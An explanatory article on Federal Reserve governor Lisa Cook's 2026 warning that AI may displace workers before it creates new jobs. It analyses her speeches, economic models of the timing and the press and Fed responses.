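# Lisa Cook's warning that AI may displace workers before it creates new jobs

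## What Cook said in February 2026

Lisa Cook is an American economist on the Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In two speeches in February 2026, she said artificial intelligence may eliminate jobs before it creates them, so that unemployment rises for a time and many families suffer. Cook (2026), in *Economic outlook*, presented the idea to the Economic Club of Miami on February 4. On February 24, Cook (2026), in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*, repeated it with some changes to a conference of business economists in Washington. She described it as a possibility rather than a forecast, and did not estimate how far unemployment could rise or how long the rise could last.

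Cook has been a Federal Reserve governor since 2022 and is the first Black woman on the board, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Moves to Fire Fed’s Cook, Setting Up Legal Fight*. Before joining the board, she studied the economics of innovation for two decades and used machine learning in that research. She has kept speaking about AI since February, including in Oakland in September (*Speech by Governor Cook on an update on AI and the economy*, 2026). President Donald Trump has been trying to fire her since August 2025 over alleged false statements in mortgage applications. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that he cannot do so while she contests the allegations, as Mueller reported in *Supreme Court says Trump can’t fire Fed governor* (2026). She was still in office as of mid-November and, according to CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*,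 was refusing to attend a White House hearing unless its terms changed.

Congress gave the Fed two goals, maximum employment and stable prices, which economists call the dual mandate. The Fed takes stable prices to mean inflation of 2 percent a year. Its main tool is a short-term interest rate, and Cook has a vote on the committee that sets it. A lower rate makes borrowing cheaper, so households and firms spend more and employers hire more. A higher rate reduces spending and hiring, and slows inflation. Because the rate affects total spending, the Fed can't choose which industries hire.

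### Some terms

That limit matters because the unemployment rate doesn't distinguish between the different reasons people can be out of work. The unemployment rate is the share of the labor force (people working or looking for work) that has no job.

Suppose a furniture plant lays off half its staff because customers have cut back. Those workers are part of the economy's slack, which means workers and equipment that are idle because total spending is too low. More spending could put them to work without raising inflation. Now suppose a company lays off its translators because software does the translating, and the only vacancies in town are for nurses. Economists call this structural unemployment. It comes from a mismatch between workers and available jobs, and more spending will not qualify the translators to work as nurses.

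The natural rate of unemployment is the rate at which inflation tends neither to rise nor to fall. It is above zero because some people are always between jobs and others are in the translators' position. Economists can't observe it directly, so they estimate it. If measured unemployment goes from 4.4 to 5 percent, the Fed must judge whether slack has grown or the natural rate has risen, and a mistake either way does harm.

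The neutral rate is the interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down an economy at full employment with stable inflation. Cook told her Washington audience that it may be higher now than before the pandemic, because companies are investing heavily in data centers and chips even though borrowing is expensive by the standards of the past twenty years. She added that it could fall once AI raises productivity further, meaning the amount a worker produces in a given time.

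### The economy she was describing

There was no jobs crisis when Cook gave the two speeches. In Miami she called the economy solid and the labor market roughly in balance. Unemployment was 4.4 percent in December 2025, little changed over the previous half year and below its average of 6.2 percent in the fifty years before the pandemic. Layoffs were low, and new claims for unemployment benefits had been steady for several years.

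Hiring was weak, though. Employers added only about 50,000 jobs a month in November and December. Cook thought this probably reflected a smaller supply of workers, owing to immigration policy and demographics, and so did not necessarily mean that the labor market was getting worse. But she also concluded that unemployment was low because the supply of new workers had fallen along with demand, not because demand was strong. There was slightly less than one open job for each unemployed person, and the share of workers in part-time jobs for economic reasons had jumped at the end of the year. She said a market with so little movement was probably vulnerable to shocks.

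She was more worried about inflation, which was an estimated 2.9 percent over the twelve months to December, and 3 percent without food and energy. New tariffs were pushing up the price of goods. The Fed had cut its interest rate three times in 2025. At the January meeting, Cook supported leaving it unchanged because she saw the risks as tilted toward higher inflation.

By the time Cook spoke in Washington, the unemployment rate was 4.3 percent and layoffs were still low. She had expanded her warning about AI over the previous three weeks even though unemployment had fallen slightly, which suggests that she was not reacting to a bad month of data.

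### Comparing the two texts

The Miami speech is mostly about inflation and the mood of households, with one paragraph on AI in its labor market section. Cook first says that AI could raise productivity, allow wages to grow faster than prices, and speed up the ideas that lead to new products, businesses and jobs. She then says she is aware that "job destruction may precede job creation," in which case unemployment might rise as the economy adjusts and cause hardship for many workers and their families.

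Cook then says she is concerned about a "dynamic inconsistency problem," which she explains as a possible mismatch between when the costs related to AI investment arrive and when its benefits do. Economists normally use the phrase for a plan that its makers will later have reason to abandon, but Cook seems to mean only that the costs come before the benefits. The benefit she names is higher productivity "that is noninflationary," so she probably had prices in mind at least as much as jobs. Building data centers adds to spending now, and the extra output that would hold prices down comes later.

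Later in the same speech, Cook gave four reasons why Americans were gloomier than the economic data would predict. One was that AI had made people unsure about the job market. She said that even those who see AI's benefits may wonder whether there will be jobs for them and their families in the coming years.

The Washington speech is entirely about AI. Cook describes AI as part of what the economist Joseph Schumpeter called creative destruction, in which new products and methods drive out old ones. She then says she had already discussed her warning in a recent speech, and a footnote cites the Miami speech, though the published texts of the two speeches do not quite match.

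Cook changed "destruction" to "displacement." Job displacement is the loss of a job because a machine or program now does the work, or because the employer needs fewer people. Job creation is the opening of new jobs, in existing or new occupations. If Cook's two words differ in meaning, "destruction" refers to the positions and "displacement" to the people who held them. She did not explain the change, so it doesn't support strong conclusions.

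The second change is more substantial. In Washington Cook said that unemployment may rise "and participation in the labor force may decline," a possibility the Miami text does not mention. Labor force participation is the share of the adult population that is working or looking for work. A hypothetical town of 1,600 adults shows why the addition matters. The town has 1,000 people in the labor force, 44 of them unemployed, so its unemployment rate is 4.4 percent. If twenty workers then lose their jobs to software and all look for new work, the rate rises to 6.4 percent (64 out of 1,000). If all twenty stop looking, they leave the labor force, and the rate is about 4.5 percent (44 out of 980). The town loses twenty jobs in both cases, but in the second the loss shows up mainly in participation, which falls from 62.5 to about 61 percent. The addition extends Cook's warning to people who lose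 their jobs and stop looking for work, whom the unemployment rate does not count.

Cook mentions hardship in both speeches. In Miami, it comes at the end of a longer sentence, as a consequence of unemployment that "might" rise. In Washington, she gives it a separate sentence with its own hedge, saying the outcome "could cause hardship for many workers and their families." She drops the Miami line about a mismatch between costs and benefits, although part of that idea remains in her comments on investment and the neutral rate.

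She also said that the Fed may be unable to fix this kind of unemployment with ordinary interest rate policy without adding to inflation, a point about job losses from AI that was not in the Miami speech.

### How sure she was

Cook hedged much more about whether AI would displace workers before creating new jobs than about how much it would change work. In Washington, she said that the country appears to be approaching "the most significant reorganization of work in generations," and that there was already evidence it had begun. She cited lower demand for labor in certain occupations, especially coding, and a rise in unemployment among recent college graduates over the last few years.

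This is fairly weak evidence, and Cook was careful not to overstate it. She said that AI has made great strides in coding, and that graduates' unemployment rose at a time when some employers were giving AI the tasks of entry-level staff, but she did not say that AI had caused either development. In September 2024, Cook (2024), in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for America’s Workers?*, had already observed that unemployment among people aged 16 to 24 was up by more than a percentage point in a year, and that some recent graduates were having unexpected trouble finding suitable jobs. Before turning to AI, she connected this with a labor market that was cooling after the post-pandemic boom. Both explanations could be true, but the graduate figures alone are not enough to tell them apart.

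Cook said in Washington that it was "too soon to see the effects in the aggregate," meaning in the economy as a whole, and that neither the course of the transition nor its intensity was known. She worded every part of the warning itself with "may," "might" or "could." Both speeches include the usual note that the views are hers and not necessarily those of her colleagues on the rate-setting committee.

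Cook's forecast in the Miami speech was very different from her warning. She estimated that growth was a bit above 2 percent in 2025 and expected a similar rate in 2026. She thought the labor market was stabilizing, and said she would keep her focus on inflation unless something unexpected happened to jobs. She probably did not think a wave of AI unemployment was likely within the year.

Cook is also optimistic about the long run. She said in Washington that the changes would be profound and "ultimately for the better," and that AI would undoubtedly bring new tasks and occupations that nobody can now imagine. She cited a finding by the economist David Autor and colleagues that 60 percent of today's occupations did not exist in 1940. Because that finding covers some eight decades, it is a good reason to expect new kinds of work eventually, but it has no bearing on whether a few bad years come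 first.

### What was new in 2026

Cook had been talking about AI and jobs for some time without saying whether the losses or the gains would come first. Of the four speeches, the one she gave to students at Ohio State University in September 2024 has the most detail on how AI affects a particular occupation. She proposed asking three questions about the occupation. The first is how exposed it is, meaning how large a share of its tasks AI could do. Cook added that AI must do them well enough, both compared with a person and by the standard the job demands. For example, people tolerate a clumsy summary of a patient interview far better than a wrong diagnosis. The second question is whether AI replaces the worker or takes over the tedious tasks and leaves more time for the valuable ones. The third is how much more customers will buy if the product gets cheaper, which economists call the price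 elasticity of demand.

Her example of this was programming. She cited a randomized trial in which an AI assistant halved the time needed for a small project. If the price of software also halved and customers ordered twice as many projects, programmers would work the same total hours as before. There would be work for more programmers if orders more than doubled, and for fewer if they grew by less. Cook left open in 2024 which would happen, but seventeen months later coders were her leading example of an occupation in which demand for labor had declined.

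The part of Cook's 2024 speech closest to the later warning is her remark that rapid adoption of AI could affect some workers quickly, and that the harm could be concentrated in the sectors that adopt it first. But she treated the effect on total employment as unsettled, and said economists did not know over what period it would occur.

In July 2025, at a meeting of the National Bureau of Economic Research, Cook (2025), in *AI*, again described both job losses and gains. She said that a certain set of jobs "may be replaced," with real pain for the people in them, and that new kinds of employment "are also being created," which suggests that the new work is already arriving. She also said that AI could change the Fed's estimate of the natural rate of unemployment, and that responding well to the disruption was very important but outside monetary policy's mandate.

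Cook had already discussed possible job losses, retraining and the limits of the Fed's tools before 2026. In Miami, she added that job losses may come before new jobs and raise unemployment across the economy. In her July 2025 speech, she had said that AI should hold inflation down over time but could push prices up "in the interim" if adopting it takes a surge of investment. The February speeches apply much the same pattern to jobs, so she may have drawn on her reasoning about prices, the other half of the Fed's mandate.

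## Why job losses could come before job gains

Cook said in her February speeches that job losses may come first, but she did not explain why. The strongest argument for that order comes from a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who treat a job as a bundle of tasks and ask whether a person or a machine does each one. Esposito and Zhang (2026) use the same logic in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* to estimate how deep and long the gap between losses and gains might be. Both work at micro1, a company that recruits people to help train AI models, and Esposito is also at Northeastern University.

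### Tasks lost and tasks gained

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, technology has two opposite effects on the demand for labor. The displacement effect lowers demand as machines take over people's tasks, while the reinstatement effect raises it as new tasks appear that employers are better off giving to people than to machines. Whether employment rises or falls in the long run depends on which effect is larger.

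*Technology and jobs* (2022), a research review, gives the office computer as an example of reinstatement, in which technology creates new work for people. Office computers created work in programming, maintenance and data management. The new jobs may be at the firm that bought the technology or at other firms in its supply chain. Demand can also grow for workers whose tasks machines can't do, because the technology helps those workers get more done in an hour.

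Suppose an insurer employs 100 people to handle claims, and software takes over the work of 30 of them. Claims now cost less to handle, so the insurer lowers its prices. After two years it has 10 percent more customers and employs 77 people to handle claims instead of 70. A few years later it hires 25 specialists to investigate disputes over the software's decisions. It ends up with 102 jobs, after several years with 70 to 77. The numbers are invented, but they show the order of events that Cook warns could happen.

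In this account, the job gains need not arrive at the same time as the losses. The insurer cuts 30 jobs because that saves money now, whether or not anyone has thought of the new specialty. The replacement jobs may eventually come from another company, in another city, or from a company that does not exist yet. When many people are looking for work, wages fall, which makes it cheaper to try new ways of employing them and so brings the gains sooner. But lower pay is part of the hardship that Cook warned about.

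*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) summarizes Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that, over long periods, new tasks roughly offset automation and so kept the labor share (the part of national income paid to workers rather than owners of capital) about stable. This is consistent with Cook's warning, because job losses could still exceed job gains in some years even if the two roughly balance over several decades.

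### Why new work takes longer

Esposito and Zhang compare two uses of the same AI system. A software company uses it to answer support requests. The company already has a product, customers, a queue of requests and a standard for acceptable answers, so it needs less staff time per answer once the system is in place. An entrepreneur uses the system to write a new program. The code may be ready in days, but she still has to find out whether anyone wants the product, make it reliable, get any approvals it needs and find customers. She will probably do much of this herself, unpaid, and hire people only if the product sells.

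A manager deciding whether to automate a task has more to go on than an entrepreneur deciding whether to launch a new product. The manager compares the cost of doing the task by hand with the cost of the computing plus the staff time needed to check and correct the results, all of which she can estimate from existing work. The entrepreneur has to guess what people will pay for something they have never seen.

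The savings on existing tasks begin on the first day, but the new products come slowly at first. Suppose that better AI leads people to start extra projects at a steady rate, and that a fixed fraction of unfinished projects reach the market each month. Early on, the pool of unfinished projects grows in proportion to time, so the total number of finished products grows with the square of time. After three months there are about a sixteenth as many finished products as after a year, whereas steady growth would give a quarter.

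Existing companies also face a delay. If AI cuts the cost of a product, its maker could lower the price, sell more and keep its staff busy, but finding the extra customers and expanding distribution takes time. Esposito and Zhang simulated an economy with both kinds of delay to measure how total paid hours change when computing for AI becomes 50 percent more efficient and starting a project takes 25 percent less of the founder's effort.

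| Assumptions | Largest fall in paid hours | Time until hours recover |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden AI gain; existing products expand at once | 0.07% | about 4 years |
| Sudden AI gain; existing products expand gradually | 4.6% | about 3 years |
| Sudden AI gain; existing products never expand | about 4.6% | about 11 years |
| AI gain spread over seven years; existing products expand gradually | 0.23% | about 7 years |

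The results support Cook on the order of events. New products take time to develop in all four cases, but hours fall sharply only when existing companies can't quickly sell more of what they already make. When they can, hours barely fall. The timing argument therefore depends more on Cook's 2024 question about how much more customers buy when a product gets cheaper than on the invention of new occupations. New occupations and products matter most in the eleven-year case, where they are the only source of replacement work.

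The table also shows that the dip in hours depends heavily on how quickly the gain arrives. Esposito and Zhang chose seven years because it fits the pace at which people and firms have adopted AI so far, and over that period the dip is so small that it probably wouldn't show up in national statistics. If the same gain spread over two years and existing products expanded gradually or not at all, hours would fall by 1.1 to 1.9 percent. They found no sign in payroll data through early 2026 that industries more exposed to AI were losing more jobs. That is consistent with the seven-year case, but they acknowledge that it is also consistent with AI having no effect on payrolls. And AI is improving so fast that past adoption may not predict future adoption.

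I would not read the percentages as forecasts of unemployment, for a reason that matters more than the choice of seven years.

In the simulation, wages adjust until everyone who wants to work at the going rate can, so there is no unemployment as the Fed measures it. In the sudden case with gradual expansion, real wages drop by 9 percent at first. Employers rarely cut pay so much so quickly, and if wages fell more slowly, they would probably cut more jobs instead. Some of the lost hours in the simulation are not a hardship, though. If people choose more free time as they get richer, hours worked can still be half a percent below their old level after fifteen years, even though people consume more.

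The simulation leaves out another delay, the time workers need to change occupations. A translator who wants to become a nurse needs years of training and may have to move. *Automation and Taxation* (2021) lists labor market frictions and skill mismatches among the things that can slow the return of work. In November, Fed Chair Kevin Warsh named such frictions in one of three illustrative scenarios, according to Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026).

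Training, regulation and the reorganization of firms all move more slowly than the technology. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* models this mathematically. It assumes that better AI leads to more new tasks, but that each improvement adds fewer than the last, so a rapid advance can displace workers faster than new tasks absorb them. This assumption is plausible, but no one has measured it for AI.

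There are also good reasons to doubt that losses must come first. Firms often take years to reorganize around a new technology, which delays layoffs too. AI may also help new companies form sooner. Esposito and Zhang cite two studies that found 10 to 20 percent more business formation in industries where AI is most useful to founders. AI has already created some jobs. Building data centers takes electricians and other skilled construction workers, and Cook (2026) reports in *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System* that their wages had picked up notably by May. Those jobs may not outlast the building boom, and few displaced programmers could take them.

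### The 60 percent figure

Cook's main evidence that new work will come is the 60 percent figure from her Washington speech, which she applied to occupations. Her source, *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024), has a slightly different finding, an estimate that about 60 percent of employment in 2018 was in job titles the Census Bureau had added to its index since 1940.

A job title is much narrower than an occupation. The bureau publishes figures for several hundred occupations, but its index lists about 30,000 titles within them, such as "Technician, fingernail," which it added in 2000. Many new titles are specialties within an old line of work, such as solar electrician. Others, such as tattooer and conference planner, have little to do with technology.

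Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of the index and discarded titles that were only new wordings. For example, they did not count "Software applications developer" because "Software developer" was already listed. The bureau does not report how many people hold each title, so they estimated it. If a quarter of an occupation's titles were new, they assigned a quarter of its workers to new work. They call the results approximate. When they checked the method against the complete 1940 census records, occupations with more new titles did have more workers holding them, but the relationship was weaker than one for one.

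Even an exact total for eight decades would not show when the new work arrived. The bureau also does not systematically remove obsolete titles from the index, so Autor and colleagues warn against using it to measure the disappearance of work. The index alone therefore cannot show whether losses came before gains.

The airplane designer, one of Cook's examples, shows how slowly a new occupation can develop. Orville and Wilbur Wright gave their occupation as bicycle merchants in the 1900 census and as inventors of aeroplanes in the next one. "Airplane designer" did not enter the Census Bureau's index until the 1950 edition, because the bureau adds a title only when enough people report it. The first jobs therefore appear well before the title does. But those few jobs can't employ many displaced workers, so the date when a job becomes common is arguably more relevant.

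Figures for single decades are more relevant to Cook's question, but they conflict. Using data from Autor and colleagues, Esposito and Zhang report that job titles added during the 1980s accounted for 3.8 percent of labor in 1990, and titles added during the 1990s for 11.4 percent in 2000. The economist Jeffrey Lin, who compared different editions of the job catalogs, found that the share fell from 8.2 percent in 1990 to 4.4 percent in 2000. The first mass-market personal computers went on sale in 1977, so Esposito and Zhang's figures suggest a delay of more than a decade between a technology and the work it creates. But because the two counts move in opposite directions, neither is a good basis for dating the arrival of new work.

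A less famous result in *New Frontiers* supports Cook's argument more strongly than the 60 percent figure. Autor and colleagues matched the text of US patents to descriptions of jobs. They classed a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers in an occupation perform, and as augmentation if it resembled what the occupation produces. For instance, a patent for automatic mail processing matched mail handlers' tasks, while one for strengthening fingernails matched nail technicians' services. Some patents fell into both groups.

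Augmentation led to new job titles and higher employment in the occupations it affected, while automation reduced employment and did not lead to new titles. To better isolate cause and effect, Autor and colleagues used breakthrough inventions from two decades earlier to predict later patents, and they found the same pattern. Automation therefore does not automatically bring new work, which depends on a different kind of invention that may come at the same time, later, or in another field. AI can both augment and automate work, and nobody knows in what proportion.

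The creation of new kinds of work also depends on demand. New job titles appeared more slowly in occupations that lost business to Chinese imports, and faster in occupations that gained customers from changes in the population's age mix. If AI reduced demand for an occupation's services, new specialties in that occupation could emerge more slowly just when displaced workers needed them.

### What a delay would do to unemployment

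A short calculation shows how a delay would raise the unemployment rate. Every month some people lose their jobs and some unemployed people find one. Let s be the share of employed people who lose their jobs in a month, f the share of unemployed people who find work, and u the unemployment rate. The rate is steady when the two flows are equal:

s × (1 − u) = f × u, which gives u = s / (s + f).

If, for illustration, 1.2 percent of workers lose their jobs each month (s) and 26.7 percent of the unemployed find work (f), unemployment is 4.3 percent, the rate when Cook spoke in Washington. If AI raises monthly job loss to 1.5 percent, unemployment settles at 5.3 percent. If hiring also slows and only 20 percent of the unemployed find work each month, it settles at 7.0 percent. In a labor force of 170 million, that is about 4.5 million more people out of work than at the start.

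Slower hiring can raise unemployment without any extra layoffs. If job loss stays at 1.2 percent and the job-finding rate, f, is 20 percent, unemployment is 5.7 percent, higher than when only job loss increased. A company that stops replacing people who leave doesn't announce a layoff, but it makes the search longer for job seekers. Low layoffs in early 2026 were therefore only partly reassuring.

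The calculation also shows why the length of the delay matters. If both rates worsened overnight and stayed there, unemployment would rise from 4.3 to about 6.8 percent within a year, then fall about as quickly once they recovered. High unemployment would last roughly as long as job loss stayed high and hiring stayed weak. A single wave of layoffs would do much less damage. If one million people lost their jobs at once and found work at the normal rate, unemployment would be only about 140,000 higher after six months. Cook's scenario therefore requires either job losses that continue for months or displaced workers who take much longer than usual to find work.

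The unemployment rate leaves out people who stop looking for work. In a labor force of 170 million, one million job losses would raise the rate from 4.3 to 4.9 percent if everyone who lost a job looked for another, but leave it at 4.3 percent if none did. People who gave up may start looking again when new jobs appear, so unemployment would fall more slowly than hiring improved.

Payroll figures can also overstate job losses, because new work often begins with founders and contractors, whom they do not count. Esposito and Zhang estimate that if such work takes one to three years on average to reach payrolls, a true dip of 0.23 percent in paid hours would look like a dip of 0.6 to 1.0 percent. The unemployment rate is less affected because it comes from a household survey that counts self-employed people as employed.

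### Cook's position later in 2026

*Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss* (Curran, 2026) reports that Cook said, in a panel discussion after her Washington speech, that AI may take five to ten years to show up in economy-wide productivity statistics. This fits her view that the benefits come late, but it fits less easily with large early job losses. Productivity is output divided by hours worked, so a firm that makes the same amount with fewer people becomes more productive immediately. If AI displaced millions of workers while output held up, the statistics would show it well before five years had passed, though they might not if firms were also spending many hours installing AI and learning to use it. Otherwise, a long wait for productivity gains is a reason to expect modest job losses in the meantime.

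Cook returned to the subject at Stanford on May 27, saying that "AI-related job loss could precede job gains." She said there was no conclusive evidence of this yet, but that it might still be coming. She also said that many businesses had adopted AI without changing how they organize work, and that the vast majority of small firms in a Fed survey reported that AI had not changed their labor costs. Many of the businesses she heard from expected fundamental changes later.

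In Washington in February, Cook said the country appeared to be approaching the biggest reorganization of work in generations and that AI would "undoubtedly" bring new occupations. She was a little more cautious at Stanford in May, saying the country "could be" approaching such a reorganization and introducing her warning with "even if, in the long run, new jobs are created." The passage mentions more churn in the labor market, but not higher unemployment, lower participation or hardship. She expected the labor market to remain stable without lower interest rates, though she considered the risks to it elevated.

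The Stanford speech also clarifies the phrase "dynamic inconsistency," which Cook had used in Miami. At Stanford, she said the costs and benefits of AI may come at different times, and gave job losses as the specific case. The phrase usually refers to a different problem. In the textbook example, a central bank promises low inflation and is then tempted to let prices rise to create more jobs. The Fed could face that temptation if AI raised unemployment while inflation was high.

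By autumn she was talking more about prices. In Oakland on September 28, she said she saw limited evidence that AI was widely disrupting the labor market, but that its effect on inflation was becoming more apparent (Irwin, 2026, *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*). She expected productivity gains to lower inflation modestly "within the next few years," but not in time to offset the price pressures she saw building later in 2026. Her timeline for lower inflation may be shorter than the five to ten years she mentioned in February, though that earlier estimate was about productivity statistics.

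Cook had voted that month, along with the rest of the committee, to raise interest rates by a quarter of a point. On October 1 she called inflation from the AI building boom one of her main concerns for 2027, as Ann Saphir of Reuters reported, and said she worried about when productivity gains would come to bring it down. She still worried that AI's harms would arrive before its benefits, but she now emphasized higher prices.

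## How the press, economists and other Fed officials responded

The day before Cook spoke in Washington, US stocks sold off after the little-known firm Citrini Research published a report on AI's risks to various parts of the world economy, according to Curran. A week later, Reuters' *Fed races to adapt to AI promises and pitfalls for jobs, inflation* described the report as a thought exercise about catastrophic job losses and the sell-off as significant but brief. Two days after the speech, the payments company Block announced it would cut about 4,000 jobs, 40 percent of its staff, because of AI.

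Investors and reporters were therefore already anxious about AI and jobs when Cook spoke. But she had given the core of her warning in Miami nineteen days before the sell-off, so she was not replying to Citrini. She was also far less alarmed than Citrini. Block's announcement came too late to influence her, but it gave reporters a large, concrete example when they returned to her speech in March.

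### The Block job cuts

Jack Dorsey, chief executive of Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, told shareholders that a much smaller team using AI tools the company was building could do more work and do it better. CFO Dive (2026), a news site for finance executives, quoted Jack McCullough of the CFO Leadership Council as saying that Block might be one of the clearest cases of a profitable company openly tying large layoffs to AI.

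J. P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, thought AI had probably played a minor role in Block's job cuts. He suspected "AI-washing," in which a company cites AI to make ordinary cost-cutting sound innovative. He noted that big tech firms had hired too many people between 2020 and 2023, and that Block's share price was 75 percent below its peak. Block had 5,477 employees in fiscal 2020 and 10,205 in fiscal 2025. Cutting to just over 6,000 would still leave it with more staff than in 2020, which fits Gownder's account. But it doesn't rule out Dorsey's, because without AI the company might need many more than 6,000 people to run its current business. Dorsey denied that Block was in trouble and accepted that he might have gotten some of the cuts wrong.

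Even a clear case of AI displacing workers at one company could not establish that job losses come before job gains, as Cook warned they may. When a company cuts thousands of jobs, it announces the cuts on a particular day and reporters cover them. If cheaper payment services allow a few thousand shops to hire one more person each, there is no announcement to report. News coverage will therefore tend to show losses before gains, even in years when jobs are created as fast as they are lost.

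### What reporters took from the speech

Reuters' *Fed's Cook says AI triggering big changes, sees possible short-term unemployment rise* and Curran's report for Bloomberg covered Cook's Washington speech the same day. Both led with her point that the Fed may be unable to counter unemployment caused by AI. In March, Reuters and CFO Dive quoted the speech again, and the investment research firm Yardeni Research summarized it in a table of officials' views, *Fed Officials on AI* (2026).

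The table shows which of the five accounts included her timing claim, that displacement may precede job creation, and her sentence about hardship.

| Account | What it took from Cook | Timing claim | Hardship sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, February 24 | Rate cuts may not counter AI unemployment | Quoted | Left out |
| Curran, February 24 | Rate cuts may not counter AI unemployment | Left out | Left out |
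| Reuters, March 2 | Higher unemployment may not mean more slack | Left out | Left out |
| CFO Dive, March | AI brings both opportunities and costs | Left out | Left out |
| Yardeni Research, March | AI is reorganizing work, and the Fed may not be able to help | Reworded | Left out |

The news agencies reasonably led with interest rates, because many of their readers are investors and rates were the main thing Cook had added since Miami. But the Bloomberg report did not mention that she thought job losses might come first, or that she expected AI to bring new occupations.

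CFO Dive came closest to quoting Cook's sentence about hardship. Its quotation ended with her remark that the transition "could also come with some costs," just before the two sentences in which she discussed displacement and hardship. The hardship sentence did circulate in March, when the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, reissued the full text of her speech for a mostly specialist readership.

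Some paraphrases made Cook sound more certain than she was. Yardeni Research wrote that displacement is "likely to precede creation," but Cook had said only that it "may." "Likely" means the odds are better than even, while "may" can describe a one-in-ten chance. The table also lists Tom Barkin, president of the Richmond Fed, among officials who had not spoken publicly about AI in the previous six months, but Reuters quoted remarks he had made on the subject in late February.

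Bloomberg's headline, "Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss," left out a condition Cook had included. She said ordinary interest rate policy may not be able to relieve this kind of unemployment "without also increasing inflationary pressure." She was describing a trade-off in which the Fed might be able to reduce unemployment if it accepted higher inflation. Curran's article quoted her full sentence.

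Reuters's February report differed from Cook's remarks in several small ways. Its headline called the possible rise in unemployment "short-term," though Cook did not say how long it could last. Its opening sentence said AI "has triggered" a generational shift. Cook had said the country appears to be approaching one, though she also said there was evidence the transition had begun. More seriously, Reuters quoted her as saying that education and workforce policy may be better suited to the problem, but replaced the start of that sentence, "While there is a role for monetary policy," with an ellipsis. The cut makes her sound more willing to leave the problem to others than she was.

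Two smaller outlets emphasized different points. investingLive, a site for traders, put Cook's claim that job losses may come before new jobs near the top of its report, along with her caveat that it was too early to see effects across the economy. PYMNTS's *Fed’s Cook Says AI Productivity Boom May Call for Broader Policy Toolkit* focused on the limits of monetary policy. The headline is fair if readers understand that Congress and the states control most of the extra tools, such as schools and training programs.

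### Waller, Barr and Barkin

Cook was one of at least five Fed policymakers who spoke about AI in February. Reuters used AI to count the Fed's research articles and policymakers' speeches on AI and related topics, and found five in 2023, around 17 in 2025 and 14 in the first two months of 2026. It concluded that officials seemed to be leaning toward the view that AI will cause structurally higher unemployment. That view is firmer than what Cook said or what some of her colleagues said in their published remarks.

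Christopher Waller, another Fed governor, spoke at a separate event on the same day as Cook. "AI is a tool," he said, adding that it would not replace human beings and calling that idea "kind of an overstated thing." According to Curran, Waller was responding to Citrini's report, so he was not rebutting Cook, who had not said that AI would replace people in general.

Waller's position is also closer to Cook's than "overstated" suggests. In an October 2025 speech (Federal Reserve, 2025), he said that with every innovation "jobs disappear, and new ones appear," and that society has to let the disruption happen to get the benefits. He asked policymakers to trust that "the long-run benefits will exceed any short-run costs," according to American Banker's *Waller*. He therefore accepts that there may be short-run costs, but he worries mainly that policymakers will be too timid to let the change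 happen, while Cook dwells on the hardship those costs could bring.

In the same speech, according to Yardeni Research's summary, Waller noted that the US capital stock has grown sevenfold since 1950 while unemployment is unchanged. This is a good argument against predictions of permanent mass unemployment, but it doesn't rebut Cook's warning, because comparing two dates 75 years apart leaves out the temporary rises in between.

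Michael Barr, a third governor, discussed the possibilities in more detail a week before Cook's speech. Barr (2026), in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, described three scenarios:

- **Gradual adoption:** AI spreads like earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, perhaps a little faster. Unemployment might rise somewhat for a time because workers' skills don't match the available jobs, but many people retrain, and real wages rise.
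- **A "jobless boom":** AI improves exponentially and businesses adopt it extremely fast. Layoffs soar, and over time participation in the labor force falls because "a large share of the population is essentially unemployable."
- **Stalled growth:** AI stops improving much, perhaps for lack of training data, electricity or capital. The main danger moves from the labor market to the financial system, as investors discover that they have built too much.

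Barr thought the research so far best fit a scenario of gradual adoption, though he did not rule out more extreme outcomes. He said disruption would most likely be painful but fairly short, and that the labor market would then adjust and create new jobs.

Lichtenberg (2026) reported the speech in Fortune under a headline about the jobless boom, *AI doomsday where many workers are 'essentially unemployable' is totally possible*. Barr did present this scenario as possible, but "totally possible" is not his phrase. Lichtenberg explains further down that Barr considered gradual adoption more consistent with the evidence. He also calls the scenarios "likely," whereas Barr called them stylized and said events might turn out differently.

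Cook's warning could prove right even if AI turns out to be a fairly normal technology, because some unemployment comes before the adjustment even in Barr's gradual scenario. The jobless boom is worse than anything Cook described. She expects new work to arrive eventually, but in that scenario demand for labor is much lower even after the economy has become far more productive, and society has to find another way to share the gains.

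Barr's message had changed little by the autumn. On September 29, *Barr* (Campbell, 2026) reported that he saw no material effect of AI on the labor market yet, but thought governments and businesses should prepare. The headline quotes him as saying "now is the time," a phrase he had also used in February, when he urged society to begin planning while adoption was at an early stage. He has good reason not to wait for the data, because training programs take years to set up, and a government that waits until displacement is obvious will help the first people affected too late.

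Barkin was more skeptical of forecasts in general. He said in late February that the only certain thing about the many forecasts of AI's effects, including those on jobs, is that they "are going to be wrong," and that they could turn out too optimistic or too pessimistic. Cook had not made a forecast, and his remark, if anything, supports her decision to describe a risk without putting a number on it. His skepticism also applies to Waller's confidence that the benefits will exceed the costs.

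Economists outside the Fed mostly discussed other parts of the argument. In the March article, Reuters quoted Adam Posen of the Peterson Institute for International Economics and Krishna Guha of the investment bank Evercore ISI, who focused on inflation and interest rates rather than on whether job losses would come before job gains. Esposito and Zhang address that timing much more directly in their simulation.

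### Warsh's scenarios and the term "SI"

Kevin Warsh, who became Fed chair after Cook's February speeches, at first put more weight on AI's benefits. In July he told Congress there would be more labor and higher wages "if this follows prior trends," according to FedScoop. He added that this shock was probably bigger than earlier ones, which makes that assumption less safe. In October he said AI would ultimately generate wealth but the path may be "very bumpy," according to ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026).

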